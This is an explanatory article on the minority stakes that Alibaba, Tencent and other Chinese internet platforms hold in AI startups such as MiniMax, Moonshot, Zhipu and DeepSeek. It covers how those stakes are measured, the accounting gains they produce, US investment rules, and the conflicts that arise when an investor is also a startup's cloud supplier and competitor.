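# Stakes held by Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese tech giants in AI startups

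## The startups, their backers and how a stake is measured

Since 2023, China's large internet companies, led by Alibaba and Tencent, have bought shares in most of the country's leading AI startups. These startups train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the investors also train competing models. The investors have generally bought minority stakes, meaning less than half of a company's shares. How much influence such a stake brings is disputed, partly because its size can be hard to establish. One investor can hold two quite different percentages of what the public thinks of as a single company.

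### The six tigers and DeepSeek

In 2023 and 2024, so many Chinese companies released language models that people in the industry spoke of a "battle of a hundred models". Six startups, each valued above $1 billion, emerged as leaders and by the end of 2024 were known as the "six little tigers", as Liu recounts in *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*. English-language coverage usually calls them "AI tigers".

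Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, is the oldest. It grew out of the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019, and the AI researcher Tang Jie was one of its founders. Much of its business is installing models on government and company machines. Yan Junjie left the computer-vision company SenseTime to start MiniMax in Shanghai in December 2021. MiniMax's products are mostly for consumers and include the video generator Hailuo and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day apart (Lin, 2026, *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing*).

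The other four date from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Google and Meta, co-founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. Its product is Kimi, a chatbot and the family of models behind it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked the model behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). News that Moonshot had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong came out in early September, and within days Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that it was also considering Shanghai.

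Jiang Daxin, a former global vice-president at Microsoft, founded StepFun, which is based in Shanghai. Few people use its chatbot, but StepFun says its models run on more than 42 million devices, mostly phones and cars. In December 2026 it paused its plan to list in Hong Kong after an anti-corruption investigation brought down Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, according to a Reuters story carried on *#階躍星辰 新聞*, a page of the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

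Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in Beijing and has steered it towards medicine. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, also in Beijing, builds AI applications for companies. Lee is a venture investor who once ran Google's Chinese business. Neither company has listed, and both have dropped out of the contest to build general-purpose models, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a Chinese profile of StepFun.

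Unlike the six, DeepSeek did not need outside shareholders for its first three years. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. It became famous for capable models that cost little to train and that anyone can download. It raised its first outside money, $7.4 billion, in June 2026 and aims to list in Shanghai in 2027, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026).

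The label "AI tigers" does not always refer to the same companies. WireScreen, a firm that traces ownership through Chinese corporate filings, published one of the most detailed accounts of who owns these companies, *Built and Owned* (2026). Its "five AI tigers" are Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek, a list that adds DeepSeek to the original six and drops Baichuan and 01.AI. A claim that an investor backs "all the tigers" can therefore be true of WireScreen's list without having been checked against the original six.

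### The platforms

Platform is the usual shorthand for a large internet company with its own users, apps or cloud business. Five of them matter most here.

| Platform | Known for | Sells cloud services | Chatbot | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping | Yes | Qwen | Qwen |
| Tencent | WeChat, games | Yes | Yuanbao | Hunyuan |
| ByteDance | TikTok and its Chinese twin, Douyin | Yes | Doubao | Doubao |
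| Baidu | Web search | Yes | Ernie | Ernie |
| Meituan | Food delivery | No | LongCat | LongCat |

Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, also turns up among the shareholders.

Cloud services are computing power that a company rents out from its own data centres. A startup without data centres has to rent this power, and in China it often rents from a company with a rival chatbot. These rivals are not evenly matched in every market. In March 2026 the three most-used AI apps in China were Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to figures from the data firm QuestMobile cited by DoNews. Platforms owned two of the three, and none belonged to the six tigers.

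### Why the startups needed outside money

Training a large model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering each user's question takes more computing. American export controls made the best chips scarce in China. The startups had little income to pay for this computing. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, about $106 million, and MiniMax's was $79 million, by Lin's figures. ByteDance planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan on AI-related purchases in 2026, roughly 220 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue.

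Even successful startups still needed outside money. Moonshot's subscriptions and other recurring sales were running at $300 million a year in June 2026. Yet by September it had raised more than $5.5 billion in total, and demand for Kimi K3 had strained its computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Even DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund behind it, eventually turned to outside investors, reportedly to retain staff. Rivals were recruiting its researchers, and stock options are a more persuasive reason to stay once outside investors have put a price on the stock.

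American venture capital firms had funded much of China's earlier internet industry, but in 2023 they were withdrawing. That year Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, split off its Chinese arm as an independent firm called HongShan. In August President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The US Treasury's rules implementing the order took effect on 2 January 2025. They banned Americans from investing in Chinese AI developers whose models were intended for military or mass-surveillance use, or had taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Americans could still invest in developers whose models had taken between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, but they had to notify the Treasury.

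Investors, rather than the US government, must determine whether each such deal is forbidden, notifiable or outside the rules, and they bear the risk of getting it wrong, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024). The Treasury received only about 100 notifications for chips and AI combined in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That document, published on 22 October 2026, proposes dropping the computing thresholds and banning investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. The final version is due by 13 March 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

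Beijing has been pushing in the same direction. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Chinese regulators, reacting to Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, had told several private technology companies to turn down American money unless they had official approval (summarized by 鉅亨網).

The dates only loosely support the idea that American restrictions pushed the startups to seek the platforms' backing. Four of the six tigers already had valuations above 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) at the end of 2024, before any American ban was in force. At most, the 2023 order scared investors away from those early rounds in advance. Other investors also still had money. WireScreen found HongShan on the share registers of four of its five companies, and government funds invested too. But the platforms had unusually large sums to invest, and they could pay for shares partly in computing because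 they owned the data centres that the startups would have to rent in any case.

Foreign investors can also buy a startup's shares once it lists in Hong Kong. The proposed American rule would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, emphasizes this gap and points to the Western banks working on Moonshot's listing. But a listing comes late in a startup's life, so it did not help a company looking for its first few hundred million dollars in 2023.

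### Valuations, shares and votes

A startup raises money in rounds, and in each round it usually creates new shares and sells them to investors. Take an invented company whose founders and investors agree that it is worth $400 million as it stands. This is the pre-money valuation. An investor pays in $100 million for new shares. The company now has everything it had before plus $100 million in cash, so its post-money valuation is $500 million, and the investor's stake is the new money divided by the post-money figure:

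100 / 500 = 20%

Dividing by the pre-money figure would give 25%, which is wrong, and press reports of a "$400 million valuation" often don't specify whether the figure is pre-money or post-money. The calculation also works only for new shares. If the investor buys existing shares from an early employee, the employee gets the cash and the company's value doesn't change.

Investors in these rounds normally receive preferred shares. If the company is sold or closes down, these investors get their money back before the founders and staff, who hold ordinary shares, receive anything. Preferred shares often carry vetoes over major decisions, and they usually convert into ordinary shares when the company lists. Headline valuations tend to be a little high because they apply the price of the newest and best-protected shares to every share in the company.

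An investor can own a fifth of a company's shares but hold less than a fifth of the votes. Suppose the invented company has 100 million shares after the round, of which the investor holds 20 million and the founder 30 million, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The founder then has 300 million of the 370 million votes, or 81%, and the investor has about 5%. Lawyers call this arrangement weighted voting rights, and MiniMax has it. In DeepSeek's June 2026 round, commercial investors accepted shares with no votes and agreed not to sell them for five years.

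Control is the power to decide what a company does, including who runs it, what it spends and whether it is for sale. A majority of votes normally brings control, but a contract can grant parts of it separately, for example by giving a small shareholder a board seat or a veto over any sale. The percentage of shares an investor holds therefore doesn't show by itself how much control the investor has.

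### Two companies, two registers

Most of these startups began as a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands with a Hong Kong subsidiary, and a Chinese operating company. Venture investors buy their shares in the holding company, where founders also keep their overseas holdings. The operating company has the staff, licences and revenue. Where Chinese law bars foreigners from a line of business, the holding company typically controls the operating company by contract and owns few or none of its shares.

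The Chinese company's shareholder register is public, while the offshore parent's generally stays private unless the parent lists. Suppose a platform has bought 15% of the Cayman parent and also holds 2% of the Chinese company through a domestic fund. A reporter who has seen the investor documents will write 15%, and an analyst working from Chinese filings will write 2%. Both figures are correct, but they shouldn't be added to make 17% because they are shares of different companies. A founder may also appear in the Chinese filings as majority owner while holding a much smaller share of the parent.

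Some of the startups are now dismantling this structure. StepFun did so in April 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), and Moonshot had unwound its overseas parent by the time it filed to list, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. When offshore investors move onto the Chinese register, the percentages there can jump even though nobody has bought or sold a stake.

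WireScreen starts from the Chinese register and traces each shareholder through the chain of funds and partnerships to the final owners, multiplying the percentages at each step. If a fund owns 10% of a startup and a city government supplied 40% of the fund's money, the city's look-through stake is 4%. This method reveals owners whose names don't appear on the register, but the stakes are WireScreen's calculations and are not found in any filing. They show who stands to gain if the startup does well. The city in the example may have no say in the startup, because the fund's manager normally casts the votes.

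WireScreen's figures are as of 6 August 2026, but the only register it had for StepFun was older than the April restructuring. MiniMax is the exception to the method because its parent is listed, so WireScreen could use the register of the whole group. WireScreen gives no number for Alibaba's stake in Moonshot because press estimates vary widely and the company has never confirmed one.

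## Alibaba's stakes and its own Qwen models

Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax and has invested in four of the other tigers. Over the same period it has spent far more on its own Qwen models, which compete with all of them. Its shareholdings have produced large paper profits, but it has not said how much came from AI startups.

### What Alibaba and Ant bought

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax is the easiest to document because MiniMax's parent company is listed. Alibaba and Tencent joined its Series A and B rounds, and Alibaba owned 13.7% before the listing, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. The article wrongly calls Alibaba a controlling shareholder, but Yan Junjie controls MiniMax through his weighted voting rights.

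Alibaba's stake in MiniMax was 13.66%, or 38.2 million shares, according to the filing. It already held 15.66% in June 2024, so it had probably done most of its buying by then. MiniMax's biggest private round, signed in March 2024, raised $654 million at a post-money valuation of $2.55 billion. New share issues have since diluted Alibaba's stake, which was 12.6% in August 2026 according to WireScreen.

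Alibaba also bought shares in MiniMax's January 2026 listing as a cornerstone investor, one that commits in advance to buying a set amount. The cornerstone investors together bought about $350 million of shares, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026), which gives no separate figure for Alibaba.

Alibaba's other holdings are much less clear. It bought into Moonshot in early 2024, paying partly in cloud credits, and estimates of its stake range from the mid-teens to 36%. China Daily (2026) lists Alibaba among Zhipu's backers, and WireScreen lists Ant as an investor from before Zhipu went public, but neither gives the size of the stakes. Alibaba also joined funding rounds at Baichuan and 01.AI in 2023.

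| Startup | Investor | When | Size of stake | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Alibaba | Private rounds, then the January 2026 listing | 13.66% before listing, 12.6% in August 2026 | Filed; WireScreen's records |
| Moonshot | Alibaba | Early 2024 | Mid-teens to 36% | Reported |
| Zhipu | Alibaba and Ant | Before the January 2026 listing | No figure from China Daily or WireScreen | Reported |
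| Baichuan | Alibaba | 2023 | Unknown | Reported |
| 01.AI | Alibaba | 2023 | Unknown | Reported |
| StepFun | None known | | | |
| DeepSeek | None known | | | |

The table helps reconcile two counts of Alibaba's investments. One often-repeated count has "Alibaba-linked" companies investing in five of the six tigers, while WireScreen finds Alibaba invested in three of the five startups it counted. WireScreen did not count Baichuan or 01.AI, which leaves Moonshot, MiniMax and, most likely, Zhipu. Its company profiles name Alibaba as an investor only in Moonshot and MiniMax, but other sources describe Zhipu as an Alibaba investment.

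The phrase "Alibaba-linked" can also cover Ant, which is a separate company. Alibaba owned 33% of Ant on 31 March 2026, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026). If Ant owned 3% of a startup, Alibaba's indirect stake in the startup would be about 1%. Adding Ant's whole stake to Alibaba's would overstate what Alibaba stands to gain.

### Why fund Qwen's competitors?

Alibaba unveiled Qwen in April 2023, before most of these investments. By that December it had released versions that anyone could download, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It launched the Qwen app in November 2025 and a new top model, Qwen4-Max, in September 2026. The app competes with Moonshot's Kimi. Alibaba also has a video generator, HappyHorse, similar to MiniMax's Hailuo, and sells AI systems to companies, as Zhipu does.

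Observers usually say Alibaba invests in these startups to bring customers to its cloud, to protect itself if Qwen fails, to get access to models and researchers, or simply to make money.

Cloud demand is the explanation closest to Alibaba's own account of its strategy. In the letter that opens Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024), chairman Joe Tsai and chief executive Eddie Wu argued that language models would drive cloud growth because training and running them takes so much computing. They made the same case for other companies' models, which Alibaba includes on ModelScope, its site for sharing open models, for developers "who need access to our computing resources".

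On this reasoning, Alibaba can profit even when a customer prefers a competitor's model, as long as the model runs in Alibaba's data centres. AI work also has a higher gross margin in China, at 60–80% against 15–20% for traditional cloud services, according to KrASIA, which translates reporting by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

Alibaba's handling of MiniMax fits this explanation. Alibaba holds the shares through Alisoft China, a subsidiary that is also the parent of several of its Chinese cloud companies. But MiniMax was doing business with Alibaba before the investment, so Alibaba did not need a stake to win it as a customer. The stake may have helped Alibaba keep MiniMax as a customer, or secure a larger share of its spending as it grew.

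Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% to 61 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026. Alibaba attributed the growth partly to AI labs' training and everyday use of models, 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. It also credited carmakers, financial firms and other industries. The figures do not show how much came from startups it part-owns.

By 2026 Alibaba hardly needed help finding cloud customers. Wu said in May 2026 that nearly all the AI chips in its servers were in use. The need for cloud customers therefore explains Alibaba's investments of 2023 and 2024 better than its purchase of more MiniMax shares in January 2026.

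Alibaba's stakes in rival AI developers give it a limited hedge against Qwen failing. If Kimi or a MiniMax model displaced Qwen, Alibaba would own part of the company behind it. But Alibaba holds only 12.6% of MiniMax, so it would receive about an eighth of any value that MiniMax gained at Qwen's expense. It would get nothing if Qwen lost to ByteDance's Doubao, and it has no known stake in DeepSeek.

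Alibaba's spending suggests that it is relying on its own technology. It spent 122 billion yuan ($17.7 billion) on property and equipment, excluding land and office campuses, in the year to March 2026, up from 28 billion two years earlier. The MiniMax shares it held before that company's listing were worth about $580 million at the price of MiniMax's last private round, in August 2025. The Alibaba unit that develops Qwen and runs its apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, according to 饶. That is more than twice the 2025 value of those MiniMax shares.

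Alibaba's leaders, Tsai and Wu, wrote in May 2024 that building ever-larger models required investment that "can only be taken on by large technology companies" with substantial cash flow. Alibaba had bought into several startups by then. If Tsai and Wu meant their statement literally, they did not expect those startups to keep up without a large company's money.

Alibaba's decision to give Qwen models away is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a hedge, because good free models limit what startups can charge for their own. Alibaba put attracting demand for computing ahead of protecting the startups' prices. Tsai and Wu said one benefit of releasing the models is that they can bring Alibaba cloud customers.

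Alibaba's stated investment policy allows it to begin with a minority stake, move on to business cooperation and, if that goes well, increase the stake or buy the whole company. A stake in a startup could in principle be the first step towards acquiring its technology and staff.

Alibaba can work closely with a developer without owning part of it, however. Its Model Studio service lets customers pay to use more than 200 outside models, including Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek, alongside Qwen. DeepSeek discussed an investment with Alibaba in 2025, but the talks stopped, according to KrASIA. DeepSeek had wanted access to services such as the payment app Alipay, and Alibaba had wanted DeepSeek's skill in building computing infrastructure. Contact resumed in 2026 because DeepSeek was interested in chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary.

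Alibaba bought an entire research institute to get a team that specialised in video and other media, and that team produced HappyHorse. Among the tigers, 01.AI comes closest to this kind of arrangement, having set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business in January 2025. Alibaba's percentage stake in MiniMax, by contrast, has fallen since 2024.

Alibaba has certainly made money on paper from its AI stakes, but this doesn't establish that it invested for financial return. In the year to March 2024, when it made or added to several of these investments, it also spent $12.5 billion buying back its own shares, and Tsai and Wu wrote that the company "did not put money into new business lines". They evidently thought of AI as part of the existing business. An investor interested only in profit might also have started selling when MiniMax listed, but Alibaba bought more.

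Of the four explanations, cloud demand is the best supported as Alibaba's original motive for investing. Hedging against Qwen's failure is the weakest, because the stakes are small compared with what Alibaba would lose if that happened.

### How share prices became profit

Alibaba follows American accounting rules, under which the treatment of a minority stake depends mostly on whether the investor has significant influence and whether the shares have a market price.

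Alibaba uses the equity method for companies, such as Ant, where it has significant influence and owns ordinary shares or something very similar. It adds its percentage of each company's profit or loss to its own results.

Alibaba values its other publicly traded holdings at fair value. At the end of each quarter, it multiplies the number of shares it holds by the market price and records the change since the previous quarter as profit or loss, even if it has sold nothing.

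Because private shares have no daily price, Alibaba can record its stakes in private startups at cost, lowering the value if a startup gets into trouble and adjusting it when the startup sells similar shares at a new price. MiniMax sold shares at $12.28 each in one round and $15.14 in the next, which closed in August 2025. If Alibaba treated the shares from the two rounds as equivalent, the later round alone would have raised the recorded value of its 38.2 million MiniMax shares by $109 million.

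Once a company lists, the gains and losses can be much larger. MiniMax offered its shares at HK$165, and they closed at HK$345 on the first day, 9 January 2026, according to Caproasia. For Alibaba's pre-listing shares, the calculation is:

38.2 million × (HK$345 − HK$165) = HK$6.9 billion

That is a gain of about $880 million in a day, without Alibaba receiving any cash. The figure is an illustration, not an amount Alibaba reported. Its actual profit for the quarter depended on the price on 31 March and the value already in its books. If the price falls in a later quarter, Alibaba must record a loss in the same way.

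The effect on its accounts has been dramatic. Alibaba reported these results for its last two financial years, which end on 31 March:

| Billion yuan | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and investment income, net | 20.8 | 87.5 |
| Gains on investments sold or revalued | 8.8 | 74.4 |
| Profit from operations | 140.9 | 50.2 |
| Net income | 126.0 | 102.1 |
| Adjusted net income, which leaves out investment gains and some other items | 158.1 | 60.7 |
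| Free cash flow | 73.9 | −46.6 |

Alibaba's investment income rose 322% to 87.5 billion yuan ($12.7 billion) in fiscal 2026, well above its operating profit. About 74.4 billion yuan came from selling or revaluing investments, and most of the rest was probably interest. The increase was partly due to losses in fiscal 2025 from selling two Chinese retail businesses, Sun Art and Intime, which had lowered that year's investment income.

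KrASIA credits MiniMax and Zhipu with lifting the total but doesn't say by how much. Alibaba itself cites rising market values across its equity investments. The only sale it names is of a delivery business in Turkey owned by Trendyol, an online retailer Alibaba controls. Alibaba agreed to sell 85% of that business for roughly 5 billion yuan, so the sale can account for only a small part of the 74.4 billion.

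MiniMax is also unlikely to account for the whole gain. Each of its shares would have needed to be worth around HK$2,200 more on 31 March than its value in Alibaba's books, and the offer price in January was only HK$165. Unless the shares rose by about that much in less than three months, other investments must have supplied a good part of the gain, possibly Zhipu, a revalued Moonshot stake or companies unrelated to AI. The portion of the gain due to MiniMax and Zhipu therefore remains unknown.

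Alibaba reports its share of Ant's results, including any profit on Zhipu, separately from investment income and with a three-month lag. Its fiscal 2026 accounts therefore covered Ant only up to December 2025. Zhipu listed in January 2026, so the 87.5 billion cannot include any gain Ant made from the listing.

The gains continued after the financial year ended. Interest and investment income reached 73.3 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, mostly because investments rose in value. Alibaba's net profit was 64.5 billion yuan, but its adjusted profit was 19.9 billion, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal article *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Ant's contribution also rose, to 3.5 billion yuan, mainly because of fair-value gains. The article doesn't link those gains to any particular company.

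Alibaba cannot pay for data centres with paper profits. Its free cash flow in that quarter was negative 34.5 billion yuan, and in August it had raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares to fund its AI plans. It would have to sell its startup holdings to get cash from them, and selling a large block can push the price down.

### Supplier, shareholder and competitor

When Alibaba both invests in a startup and rents it computers, it has two ways to learn about a competitor's business. A cloud provider can generally see how much computing a customer uses and when, even if it never looks at the customer's data. A sudden rise in usage might mean that the customer is training a new model. Investors in private companies often receive confidential reports. MiniMax's early investors had rights to information until the company listed.

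If computing runs short, Alibaba could also give chips to the Qwen team first, or raise prices for a startup that competes with Qwen. That pressure may increase. Wu said in November 2026 that changing export rules had made supplies uncertain and that Alibaba might scale back its long-term building plans. But KrASIA reported that more than 60% of T-Head's computing capacity serves outside customers, so Alibaba was not keeping most of its own chips for Qwen.

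Alibaba has a conflict too. It loses a potential Qwen customer whenever someone picks Kimi on Model Studio, but if it didn't offer Kimi, that customer might go to ByteDance's cloud. Alibaba has said it wants to sell as much AI use as possible, and Wu forecast that Model Studio's annualised revenue would exceed 30 billion yuan by the end of 2026. Most of Alibaba's AI revenue still comes from its own models, which gives it a reason to promote Qwen over the others. As of May 2026, a single division, Alibaba Token Hub, both developed Qwen and sold access to models, including setting the terms for Qwen's competitors.

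Alibaba's MiniMax stake raises a similar problem. Taking customers from MiniMax helps Qwen but could reduce the value of the stake, which has been adding to Alibaba's reported profit. Since Alibaba owns only about an eighth of MiniMax, it would normally still gain more by winning a customer than by leaving that customer to MiniMax.

MiniMax addressed part of this conflict before it listed, when it had to show that Alibaba counted as an independent investor. It said that their business relationship was older than the investment, that Alibaba had no part in its daily management and that the two dealt on normal commercial terms. MiniMax had an interest in making that case. None of these points is an information barrier that would stop Alibaba's cloud or investment staff from telling the Qwen team what they know about MiniMax.

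There is little evidence of friction. The closest documented case is the failed talks with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was not an Alibaba investment, and KrASIA attributes the breakdown only to "various reasons". Outsiders would struggle to detect misuse of a customer's information, so the lack of a public dispute is only weak evidence that the startups' secrets are safe.

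## Tencent's stakes and those of other platforms

Tencent has invested in more of the leading model developers than any other platform, but usually on a smaller scale than Alibaba. It has backed DeepSeek and five of the six tigers, and has no known stake in the sixth, 01.AI. Where its share is known, it is below 4%. Tencent also develops its own Hunyuan models, so it competes with every company it has backed.

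### Tencent's six investments

| Startup | When Tencent invested | Size of stake | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | By October 2023 | No figure from WireScreen | |
| MiniMax | Series A and B rounds | 2.6% before the January 2026 listing | Filed |
| Baichuan | Series A round, 2023–24 | Unknown | |
| Moonshot | By August 2024 | No figure from WireScreen | |
| StepFun | December 2024 | No figure from WireScreen | |
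| DeepSeek | June and October 2026 | About 3.7% | Calculated below |

Tencent often invested alongside other platforms. Zhipu raised more than 2.5 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2023 from a group that included Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. *Two Giants Compete for Position in AI* (Liu and Guan, 2025) lists both Tencent and Alibaba as shareholders in Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot by mid-2025. StepFun is the only tiger that Tencent has backed and Alibaba, as far as is known, has not.

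The MiniMax figure is again the most reliable. At MiniMax's August 2025 valuation of about $4.2 billion, Tencent's 2.6% stake was worth roughly $110 million. That is small compared with Tencent's revenue of 196 billion yuan (about $29 billion) in the first quarter of 2026.

DeepSeek was a much bigger commitment. Tencent supplied about 10 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) raised in the June 2026 round, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, about 20 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The article puts DeepSeek's valuation at $52 billion to $59 billion. The gap between those figures is about the size of the round, so they are probably the pre-money and post-money valuations. On that reading, Tencent bought a fifth of the new shares:

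(10 / 50) × (7.4 / 59) = 2.51%

Tencent put in another 10 billion yuan in October. The partnership through which the second-round investors hold their shares owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and Tencent's affiliates contributed about 9.6% of the round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The new shares also diluted what Tencent already had. Its total is therefore roughly:

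2.51% × (1 − 0.173) + 9.6% × 17.3% = 3.7%

Tencent had paid 20 billion yuan for the stake, which was worth about 23 billion yuan at the second round's post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan.

In its August 2026 records, WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek's Chinese company to Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, and 1.0% to another Tencent founder, Xu Chenye, and describes these holdings as personal exposure. But they may be Tencent's own stake, because Tencent's founders are the registered owners of some Chinese companies that Tencent controls by contract, and the combined 2.7% is close to the 2.5% that Tencent's June investment should have bought. In that case, adding the founders' holdings to Tencent's stake would count the same shares twice.

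### From online shops to AI

Tencent had long bought minority stakes in other internet companies. In 2014 it acquired 15% of JD.com, Alibaba's main rival in online shopping. As part of the payment, Tencent handed over most of its own e-commerce business, which was less successful than JD.com's. JD.com also got a prominent place in WeChat.

In games, Tencent kept its own studios while buying into others, including about 40% of Epic Games, the American company behind Fortnite, in 2012. Its AI investments look more like this than like the JD.com deal, because it has kept building its own model, Hunyuan. But its AI stakes are a far smaller share of each company. A shareholder with 2.6% has very little to gain from helping a company succeed, while one with 40% has a lot to gain, even if doing so hurts its own products.

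Tencent has been reducing its older holdings. In December 2021 it announced that it would give most of its JD.com shares to its own shareholders, and in November 2022 it announced the same for Meituan. In July 2026 it trimmed its stake in Kuaishou, which runs a short-video app that competes with Douyin. In *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*, Deng (2026) describes Tencent as moving money from older internet companies into AI. Yicai's *腾讯选择做AI公司* (2026) reports a shift from consumer internet companies to the whole AI supply chain.

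Tencent itself gave another reason for selling. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said in May 2026 that it was selling some investments faster so that it could keep buying back its shares while spending more on AI, according to Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The two reasons are compatible, since Tencent can use the proceeds for more than one purpose.

Tencent needed the cash. It went from net cash of 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March 2026 to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan at the end of September, largely because it paid for computing in advance. It still has plenty of investments it could sell. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Tencent's third-quarter results, puts its listed holdings at 505.4 billion yuan and its unlisted ones at 397.2 billion. The 20 billion yuan it invested in DeepSeek equals about 2% of that portfolio.

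### Hunyuan, Yuanbao and other companies' models

Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on new AI products in 2025, including Hunyuan and the Yuanbao chatbot, and expected to more than double that in 2026, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026). But its confidence in Hunyuan has wavered. In early 2025 it paused some of Hunyuan's training to prioritize adding DeepSeek's model to Yuanbao.

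Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2026 that the company had overhauled its model team around newly hired researchers and had rebuilt its training process in February. The first result, Hunyuan 3 Preview, came out in April and was soon running in 131 Tencent products. A larger model, Hy4, followed in November and came first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they carry out real tasks.

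Lau admitted in November that before these releases Tencent hadn't been sure its spending on training would produce a valuable model, Yicai reported. The June investment in DeepSeek therefore looks like insurance. But doubts about Hunyuan can't fully explain Tencent's backing of DeepSeek, because it invested the same amount again in October, after releasing a preview of Hy4.

Tencent's executives have said much more about using other companies' models than about owning shares in them. Neither they nor the analysts mentioned the startup stakes on the May call. Lau said that Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat, compares different models and picks what works best for its users. He also argued that paid AI services probably won't be winner-take-all, because each additional user requires more computing power, so AI companies have to charge, and a paid market can support several of them. Lau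 was talking about subscriptions, but an investor who agreed with him would have good reason to own small stakes in several developers.

Tencent takes the same approach with WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work. Tencent's managers describe it as a coordinator that chooses among models, including Hunyuan, based on quality and cost, according to 信報財經新聞's *700丨劉熾平:AI可讓微信變得更智能 有望轉化為巨大價值*. In November 2026 Lau said WorkBuddy had become the biggest customer of almost every Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. WorkBuddy's revenue was running at more than $500 million a year. 卫夕指北 points out that this is gross revenue, and that Tencent didn't say how much of it goes to the companies whose models WorkBuddy uses.

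Tencent is thus a shareholder in several of these developers, a rival to them and possibly an important source of their income. It can use their models without owning shares, by downloading some and paying for access to others, but it needs a choice of suppliers. If one developer got far ahead of the rest, it could charge Tencent more. Small investments make this less likely by helping to keep several developers in business, though no Tencent executive has given this as a reason for the stakes.

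The search for cloud customers best explains Alibaba's early investments, but it explains Tencent's less well. Mitchell said in May that Tencent had deliberately put its own products ahead of its cloud customers because it was short of AI chips. Tencent began renting out more computing power only later in 2026. Its 2.6% stake in MiniMax is also an even weaker hedge than Alibaba's larger stake.

Investing in many Chinese developers also gives no protection against setbacks that affect them all. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for overseas data centres to supply Chinese companies with computing power above a set level. Lau said the rule set everyone in China back and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. The startups in Tencent's portfolio face the same restriction.

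Lau conceded in November that Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent expected and that the company had sharply cut its spending on it. Tencent is now counting on Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat that had 30 million daily users by November, to reach the mass market.

### Rivals in the same round

The competing platforms Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all invested in Baichuan's Series A round, which was completed in July 2024 and raised 5 billion yuan (about $690 million). The other investors included the investment bank CICC, the education company TAL and government-backed funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Baichuan said it would open its next round at a valuation of 20 billion yuan.

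The companies did not publish how much each investor put in, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If the whole 5 billion yuan had bought shares at a post-money valuation of 20 billion, the investors together would have received:

5 / 20 = 25%

If that were split equally among the eight investors named above, each would hold about 3%. The true total may have been higher, because some of the money came in during 2023, probably at a lower price. A platform may well have invested more than a city fund, too. Still, it would have been hard for any of the three platforms to gain a dominant position in this round.

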